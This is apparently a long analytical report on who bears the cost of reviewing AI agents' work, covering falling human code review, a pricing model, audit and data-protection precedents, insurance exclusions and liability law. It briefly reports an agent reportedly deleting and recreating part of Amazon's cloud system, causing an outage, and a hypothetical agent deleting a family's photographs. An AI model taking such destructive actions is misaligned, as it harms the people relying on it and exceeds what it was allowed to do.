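| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent human approval | 50 | 146 |
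| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of changes that reviewers commented on rose by about two-thirds, while the number they approved without comment nearly tripled. The number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

Agarwal and colleagues analysed more than 3,000 blog posts and forum threads and found similar accounts. Developers describe skimming when they have too much to review, or handing the review to a machine.

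Changes also queued for review. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of all changes took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, though this later improved. For changes that got a human review with comments, the equivalent figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before output rose. The company recovered its speed by sending fewer changes through careful review, and late in the study it also began to approve some changes automatically.

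The company put no limit on AI spending, so compute doesn't seem to have been the constraint. By April 2026 it was paying $856 a month per active developer for Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request. It could buy more agent work immediately, but it took longer to find more people who knew the code well enough to review it.

This caused no obvious problems. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. After adjusting for how busy developers were, He and colleagues found that they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the machine reviewers caught enough faults, the company may have benefited overall.

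He and his colleagues caution that these measures would miss many problems. They had no records of service failures or customer complaints, and reverts don't capture code that works now but will be hard to change later. The company also decided which changes to label as AI-written. The study covers only one company, chosen partly because it was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

The target probably made the loss of review easier to overlook, because a merged change counted the same whether someone had studied it for an hour or approved it without reading it. He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside the target for output.

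### Has anyone brought human review back?

Amazon is the best-known possible example of a company skipping review, but it denies this. In March 2026 its retail website had several severe outages in a week, one of which stopped customers from checking out for six hours, according to Wharton's *What the Amazon Outage Reveals about Enterprise Risk*. The Financial Times saw a briefing note for an engineers' meeting that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors behind a run of incidents. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the note also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were not yet fully established.

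The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement. It said that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. Wharton writes that Amazon attributed the outage to an engineer who acted on inaccurate information. If so, a rule about reviewing AI-written code might not have prevented it.

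Tech Brew (2026) describes an earlier case, in which the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage of the company's cloud service in December by deleting and recreating part of the system. Amazon disputed that account too, blaming human error.

The Amazon reports can't establish that a large firm restored human sign-off after a failure. Even if the rule existed, nobody has published how many changes senior engineers examined, how long developers waited or whether outages became rarer. The open projects in Agarwal and colleagues' sample increased review, but the data don't show whether they did so because of failures. Many respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey had also tightened their own checks, mostly because AI-written code often looked right when it wasn't.

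There appears to be no comparable public evidence for law, accounting, finance or medicine. A useful study would need to count how many tasks agents completed, how many of the results the organisation used, and how many a qualified person checked before they were used. Software projects record this in the course of their work, but a law firm or hospital would have to compile it from confidential files. Nobody knows whether companies that use agents to match invoices normally check all of the results, some of them or none.

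### Is competition the cause?

None of these studies measured competition, and the public data come mostly from places where it should be weak, such as volunteer projects, which usually have no customers or prices. Yet open projects merged over half of agents' changes without human review in mid-2025, so people will skip review even when they face little competition.

The novelty of agents fits the open-source trend better. Developers were trying out agents in 2025, and many projects had not yet decided how to handle them. As agents became ordinary contributors, the share of their changes that got no review fell to about the same level as for people's changes. Improvements in agents can't easily explain this fall, because better agents would give maintainers less reason to review. But developers may have started giving agents more important work, which would increase review even if projects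 kept the same policies.

Low stakes probably explain part of the remaining gap between kinds of change. Projects also merge about one in seven human-written changes without review. Experienced reviewers approve more and comment less, which may be habit if the agents' code didn't improve enough to justify it.

The company that doubled its output comes closer to the worry about competition, because it accepted less human review per change in exchange for speed. But the immediate pressure came from an internal target, and a monopoly with the same target might also have run short of reviewers. Managers may have set the target because they feared faster rivals, but the study didn't examine their reasons.

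To separate the effect of competition from these other causes, researchers would need review records from several similar companies, only some of which suddenly faced a faster or cheaper rival. If review then fell more at those companies, and all the companies' agents and workloads were otherwise alike, competition would be a plausible cause. Under the break-even condition, the fall should be largest in work whose faults mostly hurt customers or outsiders, so researchers could look there first. It should be smallest where the company soon suffers from its own mistakes.

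## Who ends up bearing the cost?

A firm that pays for review can often shift part of the cost to someone else. If a bookkeeping firm spends $20 reviewing a task and raises its price by $16, its customers bear most of the cost. If it has its clerks do the checking without extra pay, the clerks bear the cost. Economists use the term "pass-through" for the share of a cost increase that customers pay through higher prices. Pass-through depends heavily on whether the firm's rivals face the same cost.

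### Why it hurts to be the only firm that reviews

Suppose four equal firms sell the same agent-run service, and each pays $100 to complete a task. Nobody buys at a price of $300, and customers buy 1,000 more tasks a year for every dollar the price falls below that. Each firm chooses how many tasks to take on, given how many the others take on.

A firm that takes on another 1,000 tasks earns the margin (price minus unit cost) on each of them, but also pushes the price down by a dollar on everything it already sells. It stops expanding when the two effects balance, which happens when its sales in thousands equal its margin in dollars. Adding up the sales of *n* firms gives

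price = (300 + sum of the firms' unit costs) / (*n* + 1)

With four firms, a $20 review at one firm raises the price by $4. If all four firms review, the price rises by $16. In general, with *n* firms, the price rises by 1/(*n* + 1) of the cost of a review when one firm reviews and by *n*/(*n* + 1) when all of them do.

| | Nobody reviews | One firm reviews | All four review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per task | $140 | $144 | $156 |
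| Sales of a firm that reviews | – | 24,000 | 36,000 |
| Its yearly profit | – | $576,000 | $1,296,000 |
| Sales of a firm that doesn't | 40,000 | 44,000 | – |
| Its yearly profit | $1,600,000 | $1,936,000 | – |

A firm that reviews alone loses 64% of its profit, while each of its three rivals gains 21%. If all four firms review, each loses 19%. Firms that refuse to go first might therefore accept a rule that covers everyone, though they would still prefer no rule.

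When all four firms review, customers lose about $2.4 million a year, counting the tasks they no longer buy, and the firms lose $1.2 million in profit. Before counting any benefit from fewer errors, customers therefore bear two-thirds of the loss, even though the pass-through is 80%.

The firms usually get some of that benefit. In the earlier example, where a firm bore 30% of the loss from each error, a $20 review saved it $15, so the net cost was $5. The price then rises by $1 if one firm reviews and by $4 if all of them do. The first firm to review loses 19% of its profit instead of 64%, and it might accept that smaller loss to keep an important customer.

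How much of the cost customers bear depends on how the firms compete. If firms sell identical services and compete directly on price, a firm that is alone in paying for review can't raise its price without losing every customer, but if all of them face the cost, they pass it on in full. A monopolist facing straight-line demand passes on only half. Customers can also do the work themselves with their own agents, which limits how far any seller can raise its price.

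A rule that exempts some firms, which might be small or based abroad, raises those firms' profits. If three of the four firms must pay for the $20 review, the price rises by $12. Each of the three loses 36% of its profit, while the exempt firm's profit rises by 69%.

The cost can also start further up the supply chain. Suppose four agent vendors sell to four deployers, and each vendor has to spend $20 more per task on complete traces. If the vendors pass on 80% of that, the deployers pay $16 more per task. If the deployers then pass on 80% of their increase, their customers pay $12.80 more.

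### How a fixed cost can help large firms

The reasoning above applies to costs that a firm pays on every task. A fixed cost, such as $300,000 a year for a secure archive and an annual audit, doesn't change what one more task costs, so in this model it doesn't change the price unless a firm leaves the market.

Now suppose one of the four firms is smaller and less efficient, with a unit cost of $130. The price is $146. The small firm sells 16,000 tasks at a margin of $16 and earns $256,000 a year. The three large firms each sell 46,000 tasks and earn about $2.12 million a year.

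If a new rule requires every firm to pay the $300,000 for the archive and audit, the cost per task is $6.52 for a large firm and $18.75 for the small one, which is more than the small firm's whole margin. The small firm closes, and the price rises to $150. Each large firm now sells 50,000 tasks a year and earns $2.5 million, or $2.2 million after paying for the archive and audit, which is $84,000 more than it would earn without the rule.

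This doesn't always happen. If the small firm survives, the large firms pay the $300,000 and gain nothing. But the possibility is a reason to be suspicious when the largest vendors in a market ask for expensive requirements that apply equally to everyone, even if the requirements are otherwise sensible.

The small firm could also buy the archive as a service and pay per task instead of bearing a fixed cost. At $5 per task, it would pay $80,000 at its old sales volume. A common trace format would make such services easier to offer.

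### What audits did to small companies

The closest precedent may be section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires a listed company's managers to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that one employee approves a payment and another releases it. Under section 404(b), an outside auditor must also report on those controls, and the company pays for both the managers' assessment and the auditor's report.

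*The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) uses the requirement's phased start as a natural experiment. US companies could delay compliance if their public float, the value of shares held by outside investors, was under $75 million. Foreign companies with a float under $700 million could delay the auditor's part. Companies just above and just below a threshold should otherwise be similar, so a difference between them probably comes from the rule.

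Iliev found that section 404 made companies report their earnings more conservatively, which was part of its purpose, but that it also imposed costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. Their owners therefore bore at least part of the cost, as we would expect if small companies compete with larger or unlisted ones that the rule burdens less.

A company's market value leaves out benefits to other people, such as lenders who can rely on more careful accounts. The comparison also provides little evidence about companies far above the thresholds, because the same audit costs them a much smaller share of revenue.

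In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that smaller companies paid more for audits relative to their revenue. Companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 for companies worth more than $1 billion. These fees cover the whole audit, so section 404 explains only part of them. In a 2025 review, the office found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption from the outside report on its controls.

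Congress created that exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It covers companies with a market capitalisation below $75 million, according to Agulnik's *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404's Effect on Financial Reporting Quality*. The exemption protects small companies from the fixed cost, but a growing company's costs rise suddenly when it crosses that threshold. An agent vendor close to such a threshold would have a reason to stay below it.

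It is still unclear whether the benefits of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act justified its costs. Coates and Srinivasan reviewed the research in *SOX after Ten Years* and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved in quality, though the evidence that the Act caused this was weak. They called the research on its net benefit to society inconclusive. The Act produced far more data than any rule about AI agents has so far, so researchers are unlikely to establish the net benefit of requiring evidence from agents soon.

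### Data protection and the loss of small suppliers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gave companies that handle personal data new duties, including keeping records of what they do with it. Researchers have studied its effects on products and suppliers.

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of demand and entry, they estimated that GDPR reduced both app use and consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run.

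The new apps that were never released matter more to that estimate than the apps that left, many of which hardly anyone used. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so when fewer people try, some apps that would have succeeded are never made. Customers can therefore lose out even though no price rises, because a product they would have liked doesn't exist. But the estimate leaves out the value of better privacy, so it can't show that consumers were worse off overall.

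Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics before and after the GDPR took effect. A week afterwards, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained relative to others.

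The overall change had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. A short study would have greatly exaggerated the lasting effect.

Small suppliers could lose business without going bankrupt. A website could drop a supplier just because it doubted its compliance, and a well-known name may have seemed safer. Deployers choosing an agent vendor could reason the same way. A small vendor with excellent traces might then lose to a large one with mediocre ones, unless deployers have a cheap way to compare them.

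### A fight over the bill for recording every trade

The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, is a database that tracks every order for shares and options across US markets. Regulators use it to reconstruct who did what and when, much as a reviewer uses an agent's trace. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the stock exchanges to build it in 2012, two years after a "flash crash" wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes.

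The database cost far more than the SEC expected. The figures below come from Brasher's (2025) ruling in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* and from the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

| | Expected in 2016 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building it | $37.5–65 million | $518 million by the end of 2022 |
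| Cost of running it for a year | About $55 million at most | Nearly $200 million in 2023; $248 million in the first 2025 budget; $156 million in the 2026 budget |
| Records in a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |

The SEC attributes much of the growth in running costs to trading volume. The running cost per million records works out to about $3.80 from the 2016 figures and about $1.60 from the first 2025 budget, using the previous year's volume. This suggests that the database was cheaper per record than planned. The total bill grew because there were ten times as many records. A company that promises to keep full traces of its agents' work could also see its bill grow if the number of tasks rises faster than the cost per task falls.

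The exchanges and FINRA, a non-profit organisation that oversees stockbrokers, own the company that runs the database and vote on its budget. Brokers sit on an advisory committee but have no vote. At first the exchanges and FINRA funded the database by lending money to the company, although the original plan said that brokers would share the cost.

In 2023 the SEC approved a formula for funding the Consolidated Audit Trail that split the cost for each trade equally between the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or FINRA. Brokers would pay two-thirds directly, but the exchanges and FINRA could ask to recover their third from brokers too. The SEC calculated that brokers would bear 77% of the total if only FINRA did so. They would bear all of it if every exchange did too. The brokers' trade association, SIFMA, put their share at over 80%, according to CFO Brew's *SEC approves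 new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023).

The American Securities Association, which represents financial firms, and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, sued, and a federal appeals court struck the formula down in July 2025. Judge Brasher wrote that the SEC had let exchanges shift the whole cost to brokers without explaining why it had abandoned cost-sharing. The SEC had also relied on its 2016 economic analysis even though the costs had multiplied.

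The court was particularly concerned that exchanges able to pass on every dollar have little reason to keep the budget down, and that brokers who pay the bill can't vote on it. The SEC replied that the exchanges had watched costs while they paid for everything and would keep doing so while they paid a third. The court pointed out that the formula didn't guarantee they would pay a third.

The incentive argument is sound but may not explain much of the overrun. Most of the $518 million dates from years when the exchanges and FINRA were lending all the money. They expected to recover some of it from brokers, which would have made them less cautious. Still, a tenfold error in predicting the number of records would have strained the budget no matter who paid.

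In the long run, who bears the cost may depend more on competition than on the formula. An exchange that can't charge brokers a specific fee for the database can raise its other fees, and brokers can charge investors more. In the short run, though, the formula determines who has to pay, which may be why the two sides fought so hard over it. SIFMA's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026) argued that brokers probably couldn't recover fees they had already paid, even if a court later ruled the fees unlawful.

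After the ruling, the SEC let the exchanges scale back some of the database's requirements to save money. In March 2026 it approved a new two-year formula, again with an equal three-way split. PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves New Fee Model for Stock Trade Audit Trail* (2026) reports that the new version bars direct pass-through fees and ends broker billing after March 2028. But SIFMA maintains that brokers could end up paying the whole cost. The same two challengers sued again, and in July the Eleventh Circuit refused to suspend the formula during the case (*American Securities Association v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission*, 2026).

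The amounts are tiny for an ordinary investor. For May to December, FINRA (2026) proposed a fee of $0.000001 per share, or a tenth of a cent on 1,000 shares. A firm that trades a billion shares a day would owe $1,000 a day. Investors have almost no reason to join a dispute over a tenth of a cent, so it is mainly the firms with large bills that argue over the fee.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the database and pay for it with money from Congress. SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and two other exchange operators had all supported public funding, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). They had spent years arguing over how to divide the cost. The SEC will take comments until 25 January 2027 and hasn't said when it will decide.

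Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, puts the saving at more than $100 million a year. That figure is hard to reconcile with the audit trail's 2026 budget of $156 million unless it includes cuts the SEC and the exchanges have already made. Under the proposal, exchanges and brokers would still have to record and report nearly the same data, and keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time.

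Public funding may not move the cost to taxpayers in general either. Congress offsets the SEC's budget with a fee on sales of securities. Exchanges pay the fee and then collect it from brokers, who usually charge their customers. If Congress raised that fee to cover the database, investors would still end up paying for it. The main change would be that the organisation setting the budget would also have to ask Congress for the money.

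### What companies spend on checking AI

No comparable public accounts exist for the checking of AI agents. For *The hidden cost of AI is now governance*, Slater-Robins (2026) interviewed analysts at Forrester and ISG, two firms that advise companies on technology. The article uses "governance" broadly, to include approvals, testing, audit trails, documentation and human review. It reports that governance probably costs companies less than tokens and software licences, but is a growing part of the total cost of AI. This is based on the analysts' judgement, not a survey of company accounts.

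Figures are lacking partly because the work is spread across IT, security, legal, risk and data teams. Companies get a monthly bill for tokens, but the time a lawyer spends approving an agent is recorded as part of a salary. At the software company that doubled its output, the coding agent cost about $19 per pull request. Fifteen minutes of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour would cost $25, but it wouldn't appear in the AI budget.

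ISG's David Menninger told Slater-Robins that the biggest governance cost in many companies has been adding controls to AI systems already in use. Adding controls late can take months of extra work. A firm that launches an agent without proper records may therefore be postponing part of the cost, so it would save less in the end than its early advantage over a more careful rival suggests. That advantage may still be decisive if the rival loses its customers in the meantime.

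### Who would pay for reviewable agents

Customers are likely to pay most of the cost when all sellers face it and customers have few alternatives. If every bookkeeping firm were required to have a person review large payments, prices would rise, and no firm would lose many customers to a cheaper rival. The increase would be smaller if customers, such as manufacturers, could easily run their own agents without the same review.

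Deployers pay for review when they act alone or can't change their prices. A firm with a two-year contract for 40,000 tasks a year at $140 each would have to absorb $800,000 a year if it added a $20 review to each task. At renewal it could ask for more, but a rival that doesn't review could offer the old price.

Workers bear the cost when their employer adds checking to their duties without removing other work. Suppose a clerk who earns $30 an hour has to check 20 invoices a day that an agent has matched, at five minutes each. That is 100 minutes of work, worth $50 a day or about $1,000 a month. If the clerk stays late without extra pay, the employer gets this work for free. Volunteer software maintainers also do unpaid checking when strangers send them unchecked code.

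Clerks who can find other jobs may leave or demand higher pay, which moves the cost back to the employer and then partly to its customers. Clerks with few other options are more likely to keep bearing it.

They can also check less carefully. At one minute per invoice, the clerk spends only 20 minutes a day and goes home on time, but misses more errors. If the overloaded reviewers at the company that doubled its output did the same, whoever depended on the code had to deal with the missed errors.

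Outsiders pay when nobody finds the errors. In the earlier example, a $20 review prevented an average loss of $50. Suppose firms bear 30% of that loss, customers 20% and outsiders 50%. If all four firms stop reviewing, each saves $20 per task but loses $15 through extra errors, a net saving of $5. Competition passes $4 of this on to customers. For each task that customers would have bought anyway, the effects are:

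| | Change in price or cost | Extra losses from errors | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | $16 better off | $15 | $1 better off |
| Customers | $4 better off | $10 | $6 worse off |
| Outsiders | None | $25 | $25 worse off |

Customers see the $4 discount on every invoice, while the $10 is the average cost of rare errors that they may not trace to the agent, so they could easily believe they had gained. Outsiders, such as the consultancies that lose work when an agent skips the three-quote rule, get no discount.

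## Do buyers, insurers and courts reward evidence?

A firm can recover some of the cost of producing evidence of its AI agents' work. Buyers may insist on this evidence before signing a contract, insurers may charge less for firms that have it, and a firm may need it to win a lawsuit or payment dispute. So far it seems to help most with contracts and disputes. There is little public evidence that buyers pay more for reviewable work or that insurers charge less to cover it.

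### Buyers may require evidence without paying extra

The clearest demands for evidence come from public bodies and regulated firms. The EU's model clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in March 2025, require suppliers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging and accept audits, though public bodies can choose whether to use the clauses. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office directs US federal agencies to write contracts that let them keep testing and monitoring the AI they buy.

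When an EU bank hires a technology supplier for a critical function, the contract must give the bank and its regulators the right to inspect and audit the supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has required this since January 2025. A vendor that refuses can't sell the bank an AI agent for that function.

These rules determine who can sell, but they don't guarantee anyone a higher price. If evidence is a minimum requirement, a vendor loses the whole contract by lacking it but gains nothing by providing more than the minimum.

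A buyer can instead award points for evidence. Suppose a tender gives up to 5 points for the quality of the traces and up to 60 for price, calculated as

60 × lowest price / vendor's price

A vendor whose traces earn all 5 points can charge up to about $109 and still match a rival that charges $100 and earns none. If the traces are worth only 2 points, the vendor can charge about $103.

A vendor gives up little by granting an audit right, because many customers will never use it. Occasional inspections can keep a vendor honest if the contract also penalises missing reviews, as in the earlier example. But someone at the buyer has to carry out those inspections.

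Evidence can also save a vendor money on sales. Large companies often send vendors long security questionnaires before they buy. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance. According to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with guests from AIUC and the audit firm Schellman, the 100-page AIUC-1 audit report replaces about 70% of the exchanges over these questionnaires. Both companies have an interest in that figure being high.

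If that is right, and a vendor spends 20 hours at $100 an hour answering each new customer's questions, the report saves $1,400 per customer. If certification costs $70,000 a year, the vendor needs 50 new customers a year to break even on this saving alone. A small vendor with ten would recover only $14,000 and would have to win extra contracts to cover the other $56,000. The Cloud Security Alliance considers the standard a good fit for companies in regulated industries such as health care and finance, where a single contract might be large enough to cover the gap.

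No published data seem to compare what buyers pay for similar agents with and without full traces. Surveys in which customers call transparency important are no substitute, because customers can say so without paying for it.

### Insurers are preparing to exclude AI

An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has an interest in how often they happen. But in 2026, many US insurers have been preparing to avoid these losses altogether.

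The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes these and a broader exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025.

| Exclusion | Insurance it changes | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
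| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) from generative AI |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury from generative AI |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage from generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, professional errors, and fiduciary liability | Use or development of AI, and claims over a company's AI policies and procedures |

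ISO's definition of generative AI covers any learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The definition is broad enough to include an agent built on a language model.

The ISO exclusions would matter little for the $45,000 invoice. They apply to general liability insurance, which mainly covers injuries and property damage, and the wrong payment caused neither. A bookkeeping firm would claim under its professional errors insurance, and Berkley's exclusion applies to that type of policy.

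In July, nobody knew how many insurers would adopt the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to adopt some version quickly. But she thought some might cover AI for an extra premium, because broad exclusions make a policy less attractive.

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), which excludes personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, makes no exception for work that a person has reviewed, so firms that review their agents' work lose the same cover as firms that don't. An insurer could even use a detailed trace to prove that a loss came from generative AI and deny the claim.

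Exclusions might still encourage review. In the earlier example, a $20 review saved the firm $15 in expected losses. If an insurer covers those losses and charges the same premium whether or not the firm reviews, the firm saves nothing by reviewing. An exclusion restores the $15 saving by leaving the firm to bear the losses itself, but the firm may then be unable to pay a customer's large claim.

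An insurer could keep the cover and restore the incentive by charging each firm according to its expected losses. The discount for review would be $15, or $18.75 if the insurer adds 25% for its costs and profit. Neither would pay for the $20 review. An insurer offers a discount only for losses it would have to pay, so it has no reason to reward a firm for protecting customers and outsiders to whom the firm isn't liable.

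### What an insurer of agents asks for

AIUC is trying to build insurance that rewards careful vendors. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that agents that passed the AIUC-1 audit could get better terms, and compared the idea to cheaper insurance for cars with airbags and anti-lock brakes.

The AIUC-1 standard covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. The accountability part calls for audit trails, logging and human oversight, according to arc42's *AIUC-1*. Vendors must provide results from thousands of simulated attacks, evidence of technical controls from a code review, and written policies. AIUC updates the standard every quarter.

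Most of this evidence is about the agent rather than any particular job. Simulated attacks can show how easily someone could trick an agent into making a payment, but not whether the deployer reads the logs or keeps its payment procedure up to date. A certified agent could therefore have made the same mistake with the $45,000 invoice. After a loss, the insurer would need the trace of that payment to decide whether the policy covers it.

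AIUC also has a conflict of interest. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, although outside auditors collect evidence and write the reports. A company that earns money from each certificate has a reason to be lenient. AIUC answers that it would lose money on claims if it certified bad agents. That is a good answer, but it is weaker if other insurers bear most of those losses.

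No insurer appears to have published figures showing that better records lower premiums. Collecting such figures may take years. Suppose 2% of uncertified vendors and 1% of certified vendors make a claim each year. An insurer would need to cover about 1,200 vendors of each kind for a year before the expected difference was twice its standard error. By then, most of the vendors would probably have replaced their agents' models. Until insurers have such data, any discount depends largely on their judgement.

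### What EU courts can do when a vendor withholds evidence

Courts can make evidence valuable by deciding who loses when it is missing. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets rules for this in cases about defective products, including software. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, but only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

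Suppose a family uses an agent to tidy its online storage, and the agent deletes ten years of photographs. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, even when it runs in the cloud. A company that sells an agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if another company built it. That company is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it wasn't careless, and it can't use its terms of use to avoid this liability.

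A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The family can claim the cost of recovering its photographs, but compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law.

The family first has to make its claim plausible, perhaps by showing that the photographs disappeared while the agent was running. The court can then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and respect trade secrets, but the vendor may have to compile a new document or present the trace in a form the court can understand.

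The court presumes that the agent was defective if the vendor fails to disclose the evidence, if the agent obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. If the family establishes the defect and such defects typically cause this kind of damage, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

In some complex cases, the court makes these presumptions even though the vendor has disclosed its evidence. It does so only if the family would find it excessively difficult to prove its case and can show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The family doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

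The vendor can rebut all of these presumptions. A trace showing that someone in the family told the agent to delete the folder might be enough.

The trace may also help the vendor share the cost of compensation. If a fault in the underlying model made the agent defective, the family can claim the full amount from either the vendor or the model developer. Whichever company pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law, and will need evidence of what went wrong.

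The directive leaves a gap, because a court can only order a vendor to disclose evidence the vendor has, and one that recorded nothing isn't withholding anything. If the law required the agent to be able to keep logs and the agent couldn't, the court presumes the agent was defective. Otherwise, the family has to rely on the rule for complex cases.

Whether voluntary records are worth keeping could depend on how strictly courts apply that rule. Suppose a vendor faces 100 claims of €2,000 each, and its agent was at fault in 30 of them. Complete records would show whether the agent was at fault in each case. Assume that without records, 15 claimants would win if they had to prove their case unaided, and 60 would win if courts readily presumed a defect.

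| | Cost without records | Cost with complete records |
|---|---|---|
| Courts rarely presume a defect | €30,000 | €60,000 |
| Courts readily presume a defect | €120,000 | €60,000 |

Keeping records adds €30,000 to what the vendor pays in claims if courts rarely presume a defect, but saves it €60,000 if they readily presume one. In general, records help a vendor if its agent was at fault less often than courts would assume without them, so a vendor with a bad agent may still prefer to keep none.

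The directive would not help a company that lost $45,000 through a wrong payment. It compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and damage to data that they don't use for work at all. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive doesn't make a vendor liable for money that an agent loses. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew it. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

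### Blaming the agent

Other laws still apply when a company's agent makes a mistake, and the company usually can't avoid them by blaming the agent. Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after buying his ticket, although the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

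Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot conversation, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The evidence that decided the case therefore came from the customer rather than the airline. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal mostly hears small claims.

Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. A company can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm or whether the company could have foreseen it, and a good trace might help with either argument.

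Even when the company is responsible, an injured person may not be able to prove a claim. Kolt warns that legal enforcement may work poorly when agents act very fast, at great scale and for reasons nobody can interpret. A customer whose agent took thousands of actions might not know which action to complain about.

### Who is responsible for what an agent buys?

When an agent spends a customer's money badly, the customer, the merchant, the bank and the agent vendor may each say another should pay. US banks have started to settle this in their own favour. In November 2026 Citi changed its user agreement to make customers responsible for what outside agents do on their behalf, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). The terms apply even if someone hacks the agent, according to 송's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026).

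US law limits what bank customers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. But the protection generally doesn't cover transfers by someone the customer gave access to, and it is unclear how courts will apply that exception to transfers made by software, especially if it has been hacked. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect such transactions to test consumer protection law.

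Bank of America is restricting AI agents' access to accounts while it develops rules for who is liable when an AI authorises a payment (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Banks may also worry that agents could move idle savings into accounts that pay more interest. Albu cites an estimate that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year.

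A signed record of the customer's instructions would settle some of these disputes. Google introduced a system for this, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses digital statements called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a linked payment mandate covers the payment.

If the customer is present, they approve the purchase and sign. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the customer's payment details. That company checks the mandate and returns a payment credential, which the agent gives to the merchant with the checkout mandate. The merchant checks that the order matches the one it offered, then starts the payment. Two receipts complete the record, and either side can use them in a dispute, as Eco explains.

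A customer who won't be present for the purchase signs the mandates in advance. These contain limits, such as which merchants the agent may use and which items it may buy, instead of a finished order.

Card networks are building similar records. Mastercard worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, which creates a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised, linking the user's identity and instructions to the agent's action. Consumers, merchants and card issuers can all consult it, according to The Paypers. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, mainly helps merchants recognise approved agents.

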